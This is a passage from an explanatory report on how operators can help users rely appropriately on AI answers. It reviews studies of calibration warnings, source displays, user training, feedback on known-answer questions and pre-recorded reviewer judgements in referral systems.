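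Warning people about poor calibration can reduce their trust. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants rated an overconfident AI's overall ability 5.22 on average without help in judging its calibration and 4.21 with it. An operator can give such a warning only after measuring the current version's calibration. Lower trust also may not change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in an answer lowered trust but did not significantly change how much people relied on the model. The test had only about 26 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

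Training users has a similar limitation. Liu reanalysed a study that gave a tutorial to people who had misjudged their own performance on logic questions. The tutorial helped them judge it better, but made no clear difference to their accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong. The estimated change was a fall of 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0).

Sources look more promising, although the evidence comes from a small study. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes 16 people answering questions with ChatGPT. In the first part, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer 13 times, and the participants accepted 9 of those answers. Across both parts, they avoided its error 11 times, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. They checked sources 30 times in all and still accepted a wrong answer in 4 of those cases. People who chose to check may have been more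 careful anyway, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the sources.

In the chat logs that Biswas and Lin studied, a program detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. About a third of the program's detections were wrong, and some links may be missing from the saved records. The difference is still large enough to show that many answers sound sourced without giving the reader anything to check.

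Telling people the correct answer had a much larger effect than any of these displays. In Experiment 3, it cut the share persuaded by an always-wrong model from 48% to 21%. An operator could build this into a product by occasionally asking a question with a known answer and showing the user whether the model got it right. Jones and colleagues gave feedback after every conversation, so it is unknown how well occasional feedback would work.

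In referral systems, the operator can also record the reviewer's judgement before showing the model's answer, and send any disagreement to a second reviewer. In the dermatology study, participants' first judgements were right on 51.0% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Those judgements all disagreed with the AI, so this rule would have flagged at least half of its errors. It would also have flagged cases where the AI was right and the person was wrong, which are worth a second review too. In the art study, the people who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, so teaching reviewers to distrust the model would lose part of its benefit.
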